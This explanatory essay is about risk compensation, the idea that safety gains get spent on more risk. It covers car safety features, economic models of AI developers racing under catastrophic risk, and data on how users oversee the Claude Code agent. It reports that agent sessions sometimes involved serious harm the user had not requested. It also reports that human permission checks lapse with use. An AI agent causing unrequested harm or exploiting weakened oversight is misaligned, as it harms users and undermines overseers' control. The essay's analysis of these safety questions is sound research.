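Airbags fit this idea, since drivers never feel them working until they crash, and the Oslo drivers responded to them less than to ABS. But the Oslo researchers had a different explanation, that drivers respond more to devices that prevent accidents. Their study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because ABS is both more noticeable than airbags and meant to prevent accidents.

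Stability control fits less well than it first appears. Drivers seldom feel it working, but the same is true of ABS, which activates only in hard braking or on slippery roads. Both are well known and advertised, so if drivers respond to what they believe about a car, they could offset the benefits of either one. Stability control may simply have been more effective because it corrects a slide without relying on the driver to react correctly.

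Motorcycle ABS is stronger evidence against the idea. Riders know whether they have it, can feel it working and could use it to ride faster, yet its estimated benefit is large. They may well offset some of that benefit by taking more risks, but the estimate already includes this effect. If so, ABS would prevent even more crashes if riders didn't change how they ride.

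## Driver assistance and attention to the road

Anti-lock brakes help only after the driver brakes, but many newer cars can brake or steer by themselves. Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls the car for long stretches while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

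Automatic braking roughly halves crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead, but researchers have found no clear safety benefit from partial automation. Drivers often turn their attention to other things while using partial automation, but it is less certain how much of this the automation causes.

### Automatic emergency braking

The largest study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between car makers and NHTSA. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Like NHTSA's first study of anti-lock brakes, it used crashes that the device shouldn't affect as a baseline, here those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Relative to these, cars with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead. The reduction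 was 55 percent for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42 percent for those with serious or fatal injuries.

These figures already include any change in how people drove. If drivers followed more closely because they trusted the brakes, they gave up only part of the benefit. The study doesn't estimate how large the benefit would have been if driving had stayed the same, so it can't be used to calculate what share was lost.

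The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of automatic braking, because the braking may itself cause some crashes in which the car is hit from behind, as anti-lock brakes seem to have done. If it increased these crashes by 10 percent, the true reduction would be 44 percent instead of 49. The method would also miss other kinds of riskier driving, such as taking curves faster.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, said that even automatic braking was not bringing the benefits people had expected (Carrier Management, 2023). His reasons included bad roads and drivers who didn't understand the technology, neither of which is risk compensation. But the brakes have been improving. In PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), automatic braking reduced crashes by 46 percent in 2015–2017 models and by 52 percent in 2021–2023 models.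 Versions that detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only about 9 percent.

Automatic braking will sometimes fail to prevent a crash, so drivers can't rely on it everywhere. When the motoring organization AAA tested four 2026 models, the brakes prevented collisions in standard intersection scenarios, but three of the cars failed to avoid a vehicle turning into their path (Automotive Fleet, *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention*, 2026).

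Some systems only warn the driver. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* describes a study of nearly 200,000 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019. Drivers with blind-spot detection braked hard about 7 percent less often and sped about 9 percent less often than drivers without it, so the system may have made them more careful. But cars with more urgent warnings, of a collision ahead or a drift out of the lane, had 5.7 percent more hard braking, Auto123 reports. One of the researchers attributes this to risk compensation, according to The Brighter Side's *Advanced driving assistance systems can do more harm than good, study finds*. The increase could also come from drivers braking hard when a collision warning sounds, which is the purpose of the warning.

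### Crash records for partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. IIHS (2024) reports that insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation did not reduce them further. Adaptive cruise control on its own may have helped in the BMWs, where these claims were 25 percent lower with it, compared with 13 percent lower with only warnings and braking.

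In police records, Nissan Rogues with partial automation hit the vehicle ahead less often than Rogues with automatic braking alone, but Jessica Cicchino of IIHS concluded that other features of the cars or their drivers explained the difference. Rogues with automatic braking had 49 percent fewer of these crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and Rogues that also had partial automation had 62 percent fewer. The extra reduction was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. It was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

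PARTS found a similar pattern in crashes where a single car leaves the road. Cars with lane-departure warnings and steering that corrects a drift had about 5 percent fewer of these crashes, and cars that also had lane centering had about 4 percent fewer. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report* (2022) likewise concluded that collision-avoidance systems brought the greatest benefits and that the benefits of further automation were less clear.

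None of these studies could determine whether the system was on at the time of the crash. If partial automation prevented a fifth of crashes while in use, but people used it for only a tenth of their driving, total crashes would fall by just 2 percent, which would be easy to miss. The lack of a clear benefit could also mean that partial automation adds little to automatic braking, or that it prevents some crashes while inattentive drivers cause others, and crash records can't distinguish between these two explanations.

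Police reports are also a poor guide to distraction. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) used data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7 to 8 percent of crashes. Police recorded phone use in less than 1 percent of the same crashes.

### From controlling to monitoring

Drivers who steer for themselves have to look at the road often, or they will soon drift out of their lane. With lane centering, a driver can look away for much longer before anything goes wrong. The driver's job is now to watch for rare failures, which is monotonous, and to take over quickly when one happens.

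Drivers may stop watching the road because they decide that reading a message is worth the danger, which is risk compensation, or because they rely too much on the car. Others intend to watch but still daydream or grow sleepy, which is a lapse of vigilance. Better information might correct overreliance, but it won't keep a bored driver alert.

Video can show that a driver has picked up a phone, which is almost always deliberate, but it can't show why, or whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it. Speeding with adaptive cruise control is more clearly a choice, because the driver sets the speed. Insurance Journal (2021) reports on an IIHS study of 40 Boston-area drivers that linked the system with speeding. The researchers calculated that the speeding raised the risk of a crash, but they did not observe more crashes and could not say whether the system's faster reactions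 made up for the speed.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

IIHS and MIT lent Volvo sedans with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. Cameras recorded what the drivers did with their hands. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) divides the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table shows the share of highway driving time in which people were handling something, such as a phone, the car's controls or food. Its figures come from the paper's preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024).

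| Group | Weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1 percent | 5.7 percent | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8 percent | 18.8 percent | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8 percent | 7.4 percent | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6 percent | 24.7 percent | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2 percent | 31.8 percent | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7 percent | 33.7 percent | 7.9 |

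IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups of drivers were distracted more often with Pilot Assist. Groups A and B were distracted more often only in the second half of the month. At first they seem to have been more careful with the system than without it.

The increases in those two groups are based on very little driving. The ten people in Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total in the last two weeks, so the group's 24.7 percent is about nine minutes. Almost all of those nine minutes went to eating, grooming and similar tasks, and one person eating a meal could account for much of it. Nobody in the group texted or otherwise operated a phone with Pilot Assist on in those weeks.

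Group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2 percent in the second. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off. The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off, but that figure comes from an earlier analysis of Group A, so it is not separate evidence.

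Drivers in Group C, which provides the most data, were handling something for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually. They were mostly holding phones or using the car's controls, but they operated a phone less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers recruited this group differently, and its training emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasized its limits. The training may have encouraged overreliance, but the researchers can't separate its effect from those of the new software and the drivers' longer highway trips.

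In groups A and C, people also became more distracted when driving manually. Some of the change over the month may therefore have come from drivers getting used to the car or forgetting about the cameras.

### Evidence that automation may not be to blame

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023), a study in Utah, better addressed what drivers would have done without automation. Thirty people commuted for six to eight weeks in cars with partial automation. The researchers told them not to use it on one randomly chosen day each week. On other days they could use it whenever they liked, and they did so more than 70 percent of the time.

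Drivers texted more and looked more tired when using automation than when they chose to drive manually. But neither difference was statistically significant in comparison with days when they weren't allowed to use automation. The only clear increase was in listening to the radio.

The two comparisons differ because people used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, where they probably also left their phones alone. A researcher who compares automated and manual driving on the same trips may therefore blame the automation for what people do on easy roads. The Volvo study's comparison of Pilot Assist with manual driving has this weakness.

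The assigned days were also an imperfect comparison, because they included the difficult stretches on which people tended to turn automation off. That should have made automation look worse, so it strengthens the finding of no clear harm. Phone use rose over the weeks both with and without automation.

With only 30 drivers, the study could have missed a moderate effect. On average, texting and signs of fatigue were somewhat more common with automation than on the assigned days, but chance could explain the difference. The fatigue result is the best evidence here on involuntary lapses, and it does not clearly show that automation made people sleepier. However, the cameras would not have detected daydreaming.

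### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Most cars with partial automation try to detect when the driver has stopped paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who had never used such a system and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as evidence that the driver's hands were on it. If it detected none for a while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If it still detected none, it added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled the automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

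The drivers received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of reminders that ended at the first stage rose by 26 percent, to about one every three miles, while the rate of those that escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned to respond before the sounds began, usually by nudging the wheel, and sometimes with a knee. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system had trained people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

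Many drivers carried on with what they had been doing. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares of time spent on other activities and looking away from both the road and the display each rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. That looks deliberate, but it doesn't show whether they were accepting more danger or thought there was none.

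Part of the increase in hands-off time could have come from drivers learning to avoid false alarms. About half of the first-stage reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. If drivers learned to trigger fewer of these, a larger share of the remaining reminders would have come when their hands were off. But this can't explain why the total rate of reminders rose. The study also examined only the time around reminders, so it doesn't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

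The reminders themselves distracted drivers. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56 percent of the time during it, because they were looking at the message on the central screen.

The stronger penalty seems to have worked better. The system locked drivers out nine times in the first week and only once in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this is mainly evidence about that driver. Overall, drivers' longest lapses became rarer and short ones more common. IIHS says that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, so the short lapses matter too. The study therefore can't show whether the drivers were safer by the end of the month.

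In the Utah study, warnings also became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers received several a minute and treated them as a nuisance, silencing them with a light touch on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders should start earlier and escalate faster, but they have not tested this. A camera that follows the driver's eyes could catch someone who nudges the wheel while looking at a phone. It would be less useful against daydreaming, because a driver can look straight ahead without paying attention.

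## Models of when a safety gain is spent on more risk

The offset shares in the cases so far range from about 0 to more than 1. Several models describe when the offset should be large. In each, going further brings someone more benefit but also more risk. The recent models are about companies developing AI, but much of the reasoning would also apply to a mine owner or a racing driver.

### A developer choosing how much risk to take

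The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, imagines a company about to release an AI system, which will either cause a catastrophe that kills everyone or turn out to be safe. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses how capable to make the system, C. The chance of survival is

exp(−C/S)

This is 1 when C is 0. It falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is large. If everyone survives, the company gets a value of C + k, where k is the value of going without the technology. A catastrophe counts as 0, so a positive k means that life without the AI system is better than death. The company wants to maximize its expected value:

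exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best C, take the derivative and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. That gives C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is less than k, the company does best with C = 0, which means not using the technology at all. Otherwise, putting the best C back into the first formula gives a chance of survival of

exp(−(1 − k/S))

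As S grows, k/S shrinks, and the probability of survival falls toward exp(−1), or about 0.37. More safety work therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the company knows exactly how dangerous its system is.

This happens because the company adds capability until the proportional gain in the value of surviving, 1/(C + k) per unit of capability, equals the proportional loss in the chance of surviving, 1/S. At that point C + k = S, so doubling S doubles C + k. Since k is fixed, C must more than double. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises C from 1 to 3, so capability triples when safety work doubles.

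If k is 0, the company chooses C = S, and the chance of survival is 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work. Wilde's risk homeostasis also predicts a complete offset, but nobody in this model has a target level of risk. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, which means the company considers life without AI worse than death.

### The performance boundary

In reality C can't rise forever. The company would reach a performance boundary, where more capability would cost more than it brought in or the company couldn't achieve it, and would stop there even if a catastrophe were impossible. In the table, this boundary is at C = 3 and k stays at 1. The last two columns compare each row with the one above.

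| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance if C had not changed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | undefined |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

At S = 1 the technology is so dangerous that the company does not use it, and everyone survives. At S = 2 it is worth using, which introduces some risk. The offset share is undefined for this step because there was no risk to reduce. At S = 4 the company has reached the upper limit of C = 3. At S = 8 it would choose C = 7 if it could, but C stays at 3, so all the additional safety work increases the chance of survival.

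Survival recovers slowly, returning to 0.61 only when S reaches 6, and no amount of safety work brings it back to 1.

Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, which might save passengers a few minutes and a little money.

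The company's expected value rises at every step in the table, from 1 to 1.21, 1.89 and 2.75, because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. Someone who gets nothing from the technology but would die in the catastrophe is worse off at S = 2 and S = 4 than at S = 1. In the model, a company and the public therefore have different reasons to want safety work, even when they agree about the danger.

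The formula for survival affects how long survival falls before it recovers. Trammell writes that the results also hold if the chance of survival is S/(C + S). But with that formula, a company always wants more capability once S exceeds k, so it goes straight from no capability to the boundary. In the example, survival would drop only as S passed 1, from 1 to about 0.25, and would then rise to 0.4 at S = 2 and 0.57 at S = 4.

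The effect also depends on which systems the work makes safer. Both formulas assume that safety work helps at every level of capability, so that added capability brings less risk than it otherwise would. Work that protects only against the dangers of a modest system the company would have released anyway gives the company no reason to build a more powerful one. Trammell suggests favoring such work, other things being equal.

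### Misjudged safety and delay

A company may also be wrong about how safe its system is. If it believes safety work is twice as effective as it really is, it chooses C = 2S − k. The next table compares its chance of survival with the chances of a company that judges the risk correctly and a company that ignores the risk and always builds the most capable system it can.

| Safety work (S) | Judges risk correctly | Overestimates safety work | Ignores risk |
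|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At S = 1 the overconfident company builds a system with C = 1. It thinks the chance of survival is 0.61, but the real chance is 0.37. Its real expected value is 0.74, compared with 1 if it had done nothing. Unlike a deliberate choice to take more risk, overreliance can leave even the company worse off.

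Without a boundary, overestimating safety by a constant factor, as in this case, doesn't change whether more safety work helps or harms. The offset grows if the company overestimates each improvement, for example by thinking that twice as much safety work has made its system four times as safe. Trammell therefore prefers safety measures that work better than people think. One reader of his post concluded that it is worth telling people when a measure has removed much less risk than they believe.

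Companies also take time to respond. If S rises from 2 to 4, a system released before the company adjusts has a 0.78 chance of being safe, and one released afterwards has a 0.47 chance. Anyone who looked only at the early releases would conclude that the safety work had succeeded. Drivers may also respond slowly, since they have to notice that their cars are safer and then change their habits. A long delay improves safety while it lasts, but it makes the final offset hard to measure.

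Trammell leaves out the possibility that the company would do less safety work of its own because other people are already doing it, which economists call crowding out. That would reduce the benefit of outside safety work even if the company's systems became no more capable.

### If nobody is holding back

The main objection to applying this model to AI, raised by a reader in reply to Trammell, is that companies may not be holding back. If companies already release all the capability they can, regardless of the danger, they have none left to release when their systems become safer, so safety work reduces the risk. In the last column of the second table, the company that ignores risk becomes safer with every increase in S, although it is never safer than a careful company with the same S.

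Trammell largely agreed. He thought in 2024 that safety concerns were not limiting capability much, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he expected this to change. A company that could build something with enormous benefits and a large risk of catastrophe would have good reason to hold back, and safety work might then lead it to go much further. He also said he didn't know whether risk compensation would matter much for AI.

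So the objection holds only while companies show little restraint, and checking whether that is true takes evidence from outside the model. The reader added that if companies did become cautious, the greatest danger might come from the company that thought the risk was lowest. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which could restrain that company.

The argument in Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) depends on companies holding back only over problems their leaders understand. Leaders and governments are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed while they can see an unsolved problem with it, but they may allow it if the remaining problems are too obscure for them to understand. Solving an obvious problem could therefore bring deployment forward while the obscure ones remained. In the model above, this is like moving S past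 k, when a company that was not using the technology starts to use it.

### When rivals spend the gain

The company in Trammell's model has no competitors. The political scientist Robert Trager addressed competition in an August 2022 working paper with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. An interactive version, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, followed that December.

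Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains the model with a curve that shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system safer at the same level of performance. But each company can now get more performance by accepting more risk, and it needs that performance to beat its rivals. If they all do this, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

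A simplified example, with different equations from the working paper's, shows how. Two companies compete for a prize of fixed value. Each company's expected share of the prize equals its share of their combined capability, and the chance of survival is exp(−combined capability/S), where S is the level of safety. If both have capability C, a little more raises a company's expected share at the proportional rate 1/(2C) and lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. A company stops gaining from more capability when these rates are equal, at C = S/2. Their combined capability is then S, so the chance of survival is about 0.37 however much safety work anyone does.

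If both companies halved their capability, each could still expect half the prize, and survival would rise to 0.61. But either one could then gain by moving slightly ahead. A single company that was sure of the prize would take no risk, so competition causes the entire offset in this example.

Once companies reach the performance boundary, they can't use a safety gain to take more risk. If neither company in the example can exceed a capability of 2, safety work begins to help when S passes 4, and at S = 8 the probability of survival is 0.61. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may not help when companies are fairly cautious, and that only the largest are sure to help. If companies are reckless and already at the boundary, every improvement helps. This extends the no-restraint objection to several companies.

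Safety research may, however, also help companies build more capable systems, which would push the boundary outward and allow some offsetting even there. Modeling Cooperation considers an offset share above 1 highly unlikely in practice, because the safety improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the competition would have to take a particular mathematical form. Trammell gets a share above 1 without any competition, but he also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability.

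### Rivals who can watch each other

In several models from 2026, companies can respond to what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies whose development may trigger a disaster that ends profits for both. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the proportional gain in profit from continuing equals the rate at which disaster strikes. This comparison is much the same as in the single-company model, so safer development would move the stopping point further out. If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain.

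Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), leads to a more hopeful conclusion about some safety work. In it, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only when a company's capability gets ahead of that research. Companies can race, or they can keep level with safety research and face no risk.

Suppose a company's profit grows at a rate of α = 2 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of β = 1 from its rival's, and safety research moves at *g* = 0.5 times the companies' top speed. If the disaster rate is the same however far ahead the companies get, lasting restraint requires that rate to be at least (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. Cutting the disaster rate from 0.7 to 0.4 would therefore make lasting restraint impossible, and both companies would race.

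Speeding up safety research has the opposite effect. At nine-tenths of top speed, the threshold falls to 0.1. Companies can then sustain restraint at a disaster rate of 0.4, because they lose little by waiting, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These results assume that companies can see each other's progress. If they can hide it for a while, they gain more from cheating, and restraint is harder to sustain.

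In this model, safety work can start a race if it makes running ahead less dangerous, but it can prevent one if it speeds up progress toward making more capable systems safe. A real research program might do both, and the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares safety spending with a limit on speed. The model has three companies and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if they race. Raising the share of computing power each company uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers this to 54 percent, but leaves each with its incentive to win the race. A shared rule on how much they spend on capability research lowers it to 4 percent. These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to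 safety controls and audits but to no limit on speed.

### "A Climb to Armageddon"

Safety work might also be harmful without anyone choosing to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is 4 feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually. It would be kinder to refuse, because a fall from 4 feet may only break a few bones. The philosophers, who published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, apply this to AI with four premises:

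1. Certain Failure: AI will have a serious safety failure at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the world to turn out.
3. Comparison: with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Common Decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

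It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but its conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask which premise to give up. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments or locking doors, because these precautions don't make the instruments or the burglars more dangerous.

Optimists reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety, but it would also become better at causing harm, and even a brief period in which the danger outpaced the safeguards could be disastrous.

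These are good reasons to expect some failures, but the argument holds only if failure is nearly certain. Suppose that AI without safety measures is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people, and that a failure with them would kill 100,000. If failure is still certain, the measures cause 90,000 more deaths. If they reduce its probability to less than 10 percent, they save lives on average. The climber could also stop climbing, and one reader of the paper's forum posting objected that the main safety measure many people want is a pause in AI development, which doesn't resemble chalk.

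Others target Getting Worse by reducing the damage from a failure, as a net or a cushion would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such mitigation depends on the same fallible people, that some harm can't be undone, and that mitigation may delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff might be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall. A measure that both prevents failures and limits their damage can therefore be worth having even if it lets AI become more powerful.

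The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that the first failure isn't all that matters. A worse failure might teach people more, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. They also imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but saving it is still obviously right. They classify this as an objection to Comparison. It seems to count against Getting Worse instead, because the first disaster is larger and the world is still better off.

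They reply that the lesson from one failure wouldn't change the argument about the next, that nobody can predict the balance of benefits and harms, and that a final catastrophe may not be inevitable. The third reply is hard to reconcile with Certain Failure. Someone could be sure of a disaster that kills 10,000 people and unsure of one that kills everyone, but if the worst case is avoidable, preventing it is a reason for safety work.

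Comparison also assumes that AI will keep getting more powerful until it fails. That is most likely if companies ignore the danger, in which case the offset in the other models disappears. Safety measures would still delay the first failure, and AI would be more powerful by then, even though nobody had responded to the measures. The no-restraint objection therefore doesn't answer this argument, but a performance boundary would, because once AI stopped becoming more powerful, a later failure would be no worse than an earlier one.

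### What the models predict

We should expect people to offset more of a safety gain the more fear of an accident was holding them back. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol because it is so dangerous. If heroin were as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular and eventually kill more people than it does now. He thinks the same effect explains why racing drivers seem to offset more than ordinary drivers.

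A large improvement should help more reliably than a small one. As a device gets better, harm may rise at first and then fall once people have nothing more to gain from taking extra risk. A rule that limits the activity should have the same effect as the performance boundary, so a device introduced with a binding limit should keep more of its benefit than the device alone.

People can't respond to a safety device they haven't noticed, but those who greatly overrate one should take enough extra risk to more than cancel its benefit. This extra risk should also grow as people learn about the device, so early studies should find a larger benefit than later ones.

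Finally, competitors should offset more of a safety gain than people without rivals. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects risk-taking in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's previous choice. To test the offset itself, an experimenter would have to make the technology safer for some pairs of players and see whether they took more risks than the others.

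All these predictions are easy to defend after the fact, whatever the result. A researcher who finds a large offset can say that people were holding back, and one who finds none can say that they had already reached the boundary. Wilde's target level of risk has the same weakness because it isn't measured. A fair test would estimate, before the device arrives, how much people are holding back. For example, researchers could ask mine owners which seams they would open if gas couldn't explode, then check which ones they open once they have the lamp.

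## Oversight tools for AI systems

No such test seems to exist for AI oversight tools, but companies have begun to publish figures on how people use them. An oversight tool is anything that lets people check, limit or stop an AI system, such as a monitor, a permission prompt or a review. Risk compensation would mean that better oversight led people to give a system more autonomy, release it more widely or review its work less than they otherwise would. People also do these things when AI becomes more capable or cheaper, so a rise in autonomy doesn't show that oversight caused it.

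Users decide how closely to watch an AI agent while it works, and developers decide who can use it and what it can access. There is much better data on users' decisions than on developers'.

### Experienced users and automatic approval

Most of the data comes from Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude writes and runs code on a person's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before changing a file or running a command, but users could approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, and people with 750 sessions did it more than 40 percent of the time.

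Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but do it by watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence for it. Someone who approves each step can stop Claude by refusing, so they seldom need to interrupt. Turns without approvals probably contain more actions. If they contain twice as many, interrupting 9 percent of them means slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5 percent of the shorter turns. The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

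The two groups may also be different kinds of people. The data covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have trusted Claude more from the start.

Even if experience did change people's habits, the change need not be risk compensation, because users got no new safeguard between their first session and their 750th. They were learning how far to trust the tool, much as miners followed the bolting pattern strictly until they got used to roof bolts. Some of that trust was deserved, since among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

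People were less involved when AI agents did harder work. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a human had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent of those on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### Sandboxes and automatic checks

A sandbox is a barrier that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use, and presents sandboxing as a way to make Claude safer and more autonomous. Anthropic deliberately exchanged human checks for a stronger barrier. The 84 percent measures the drop in checks rather than any change in harm, so it is not an offset share. Many of the missing prompts would have been for actions that could do little damage inside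 the sandbox.

The prompts had given little protection anyway. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that users approved about 93 percent of them and gave them less attention the more they saw. A high approval rate could mean that most requests were harmless, so the company tested people directly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. Only 13.6 percent refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

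That decline looks more like a lapse in attention than a decision to accept more danger. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for permission, so they can be critical when there is something worth reading.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89 percent of the commands the testers saw. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and says business customers who use it ship about 25 percent more code changes.

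These figures allow a rough estimate of the offset share. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands, people would let through about 86 and auto mode about 11. If dangerous attempts rose by 25 percent along with the output, auto mode would let through about 14, for an offset share of only 0.04. Attempts would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the gain.

The true share could be much higher. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been more careless than real users. The number of code changes may also be a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks, and people who do that may also give it access to more important systems. But a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks turned off, and for those users auto mode adds a check.

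Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This suggests users had not offset the whole gain, but they chose their own mode, and the percentages don't show how many sessions of each kind there were in total, including those not flagged.

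### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many as before.

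The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is a good sign for each change, but the total number of faults can still rise when there are more changes. At a constant rate, a company that reverts 20 times in 1,000 changes would revert 62 times in 3,100. The real company's share fell, so its total must have risen slightly less than that. For individual developers, the researchers estimate that AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reverts, so there were 40 percent more reverts to deal with even though each change was about a fifth less likely to be one.

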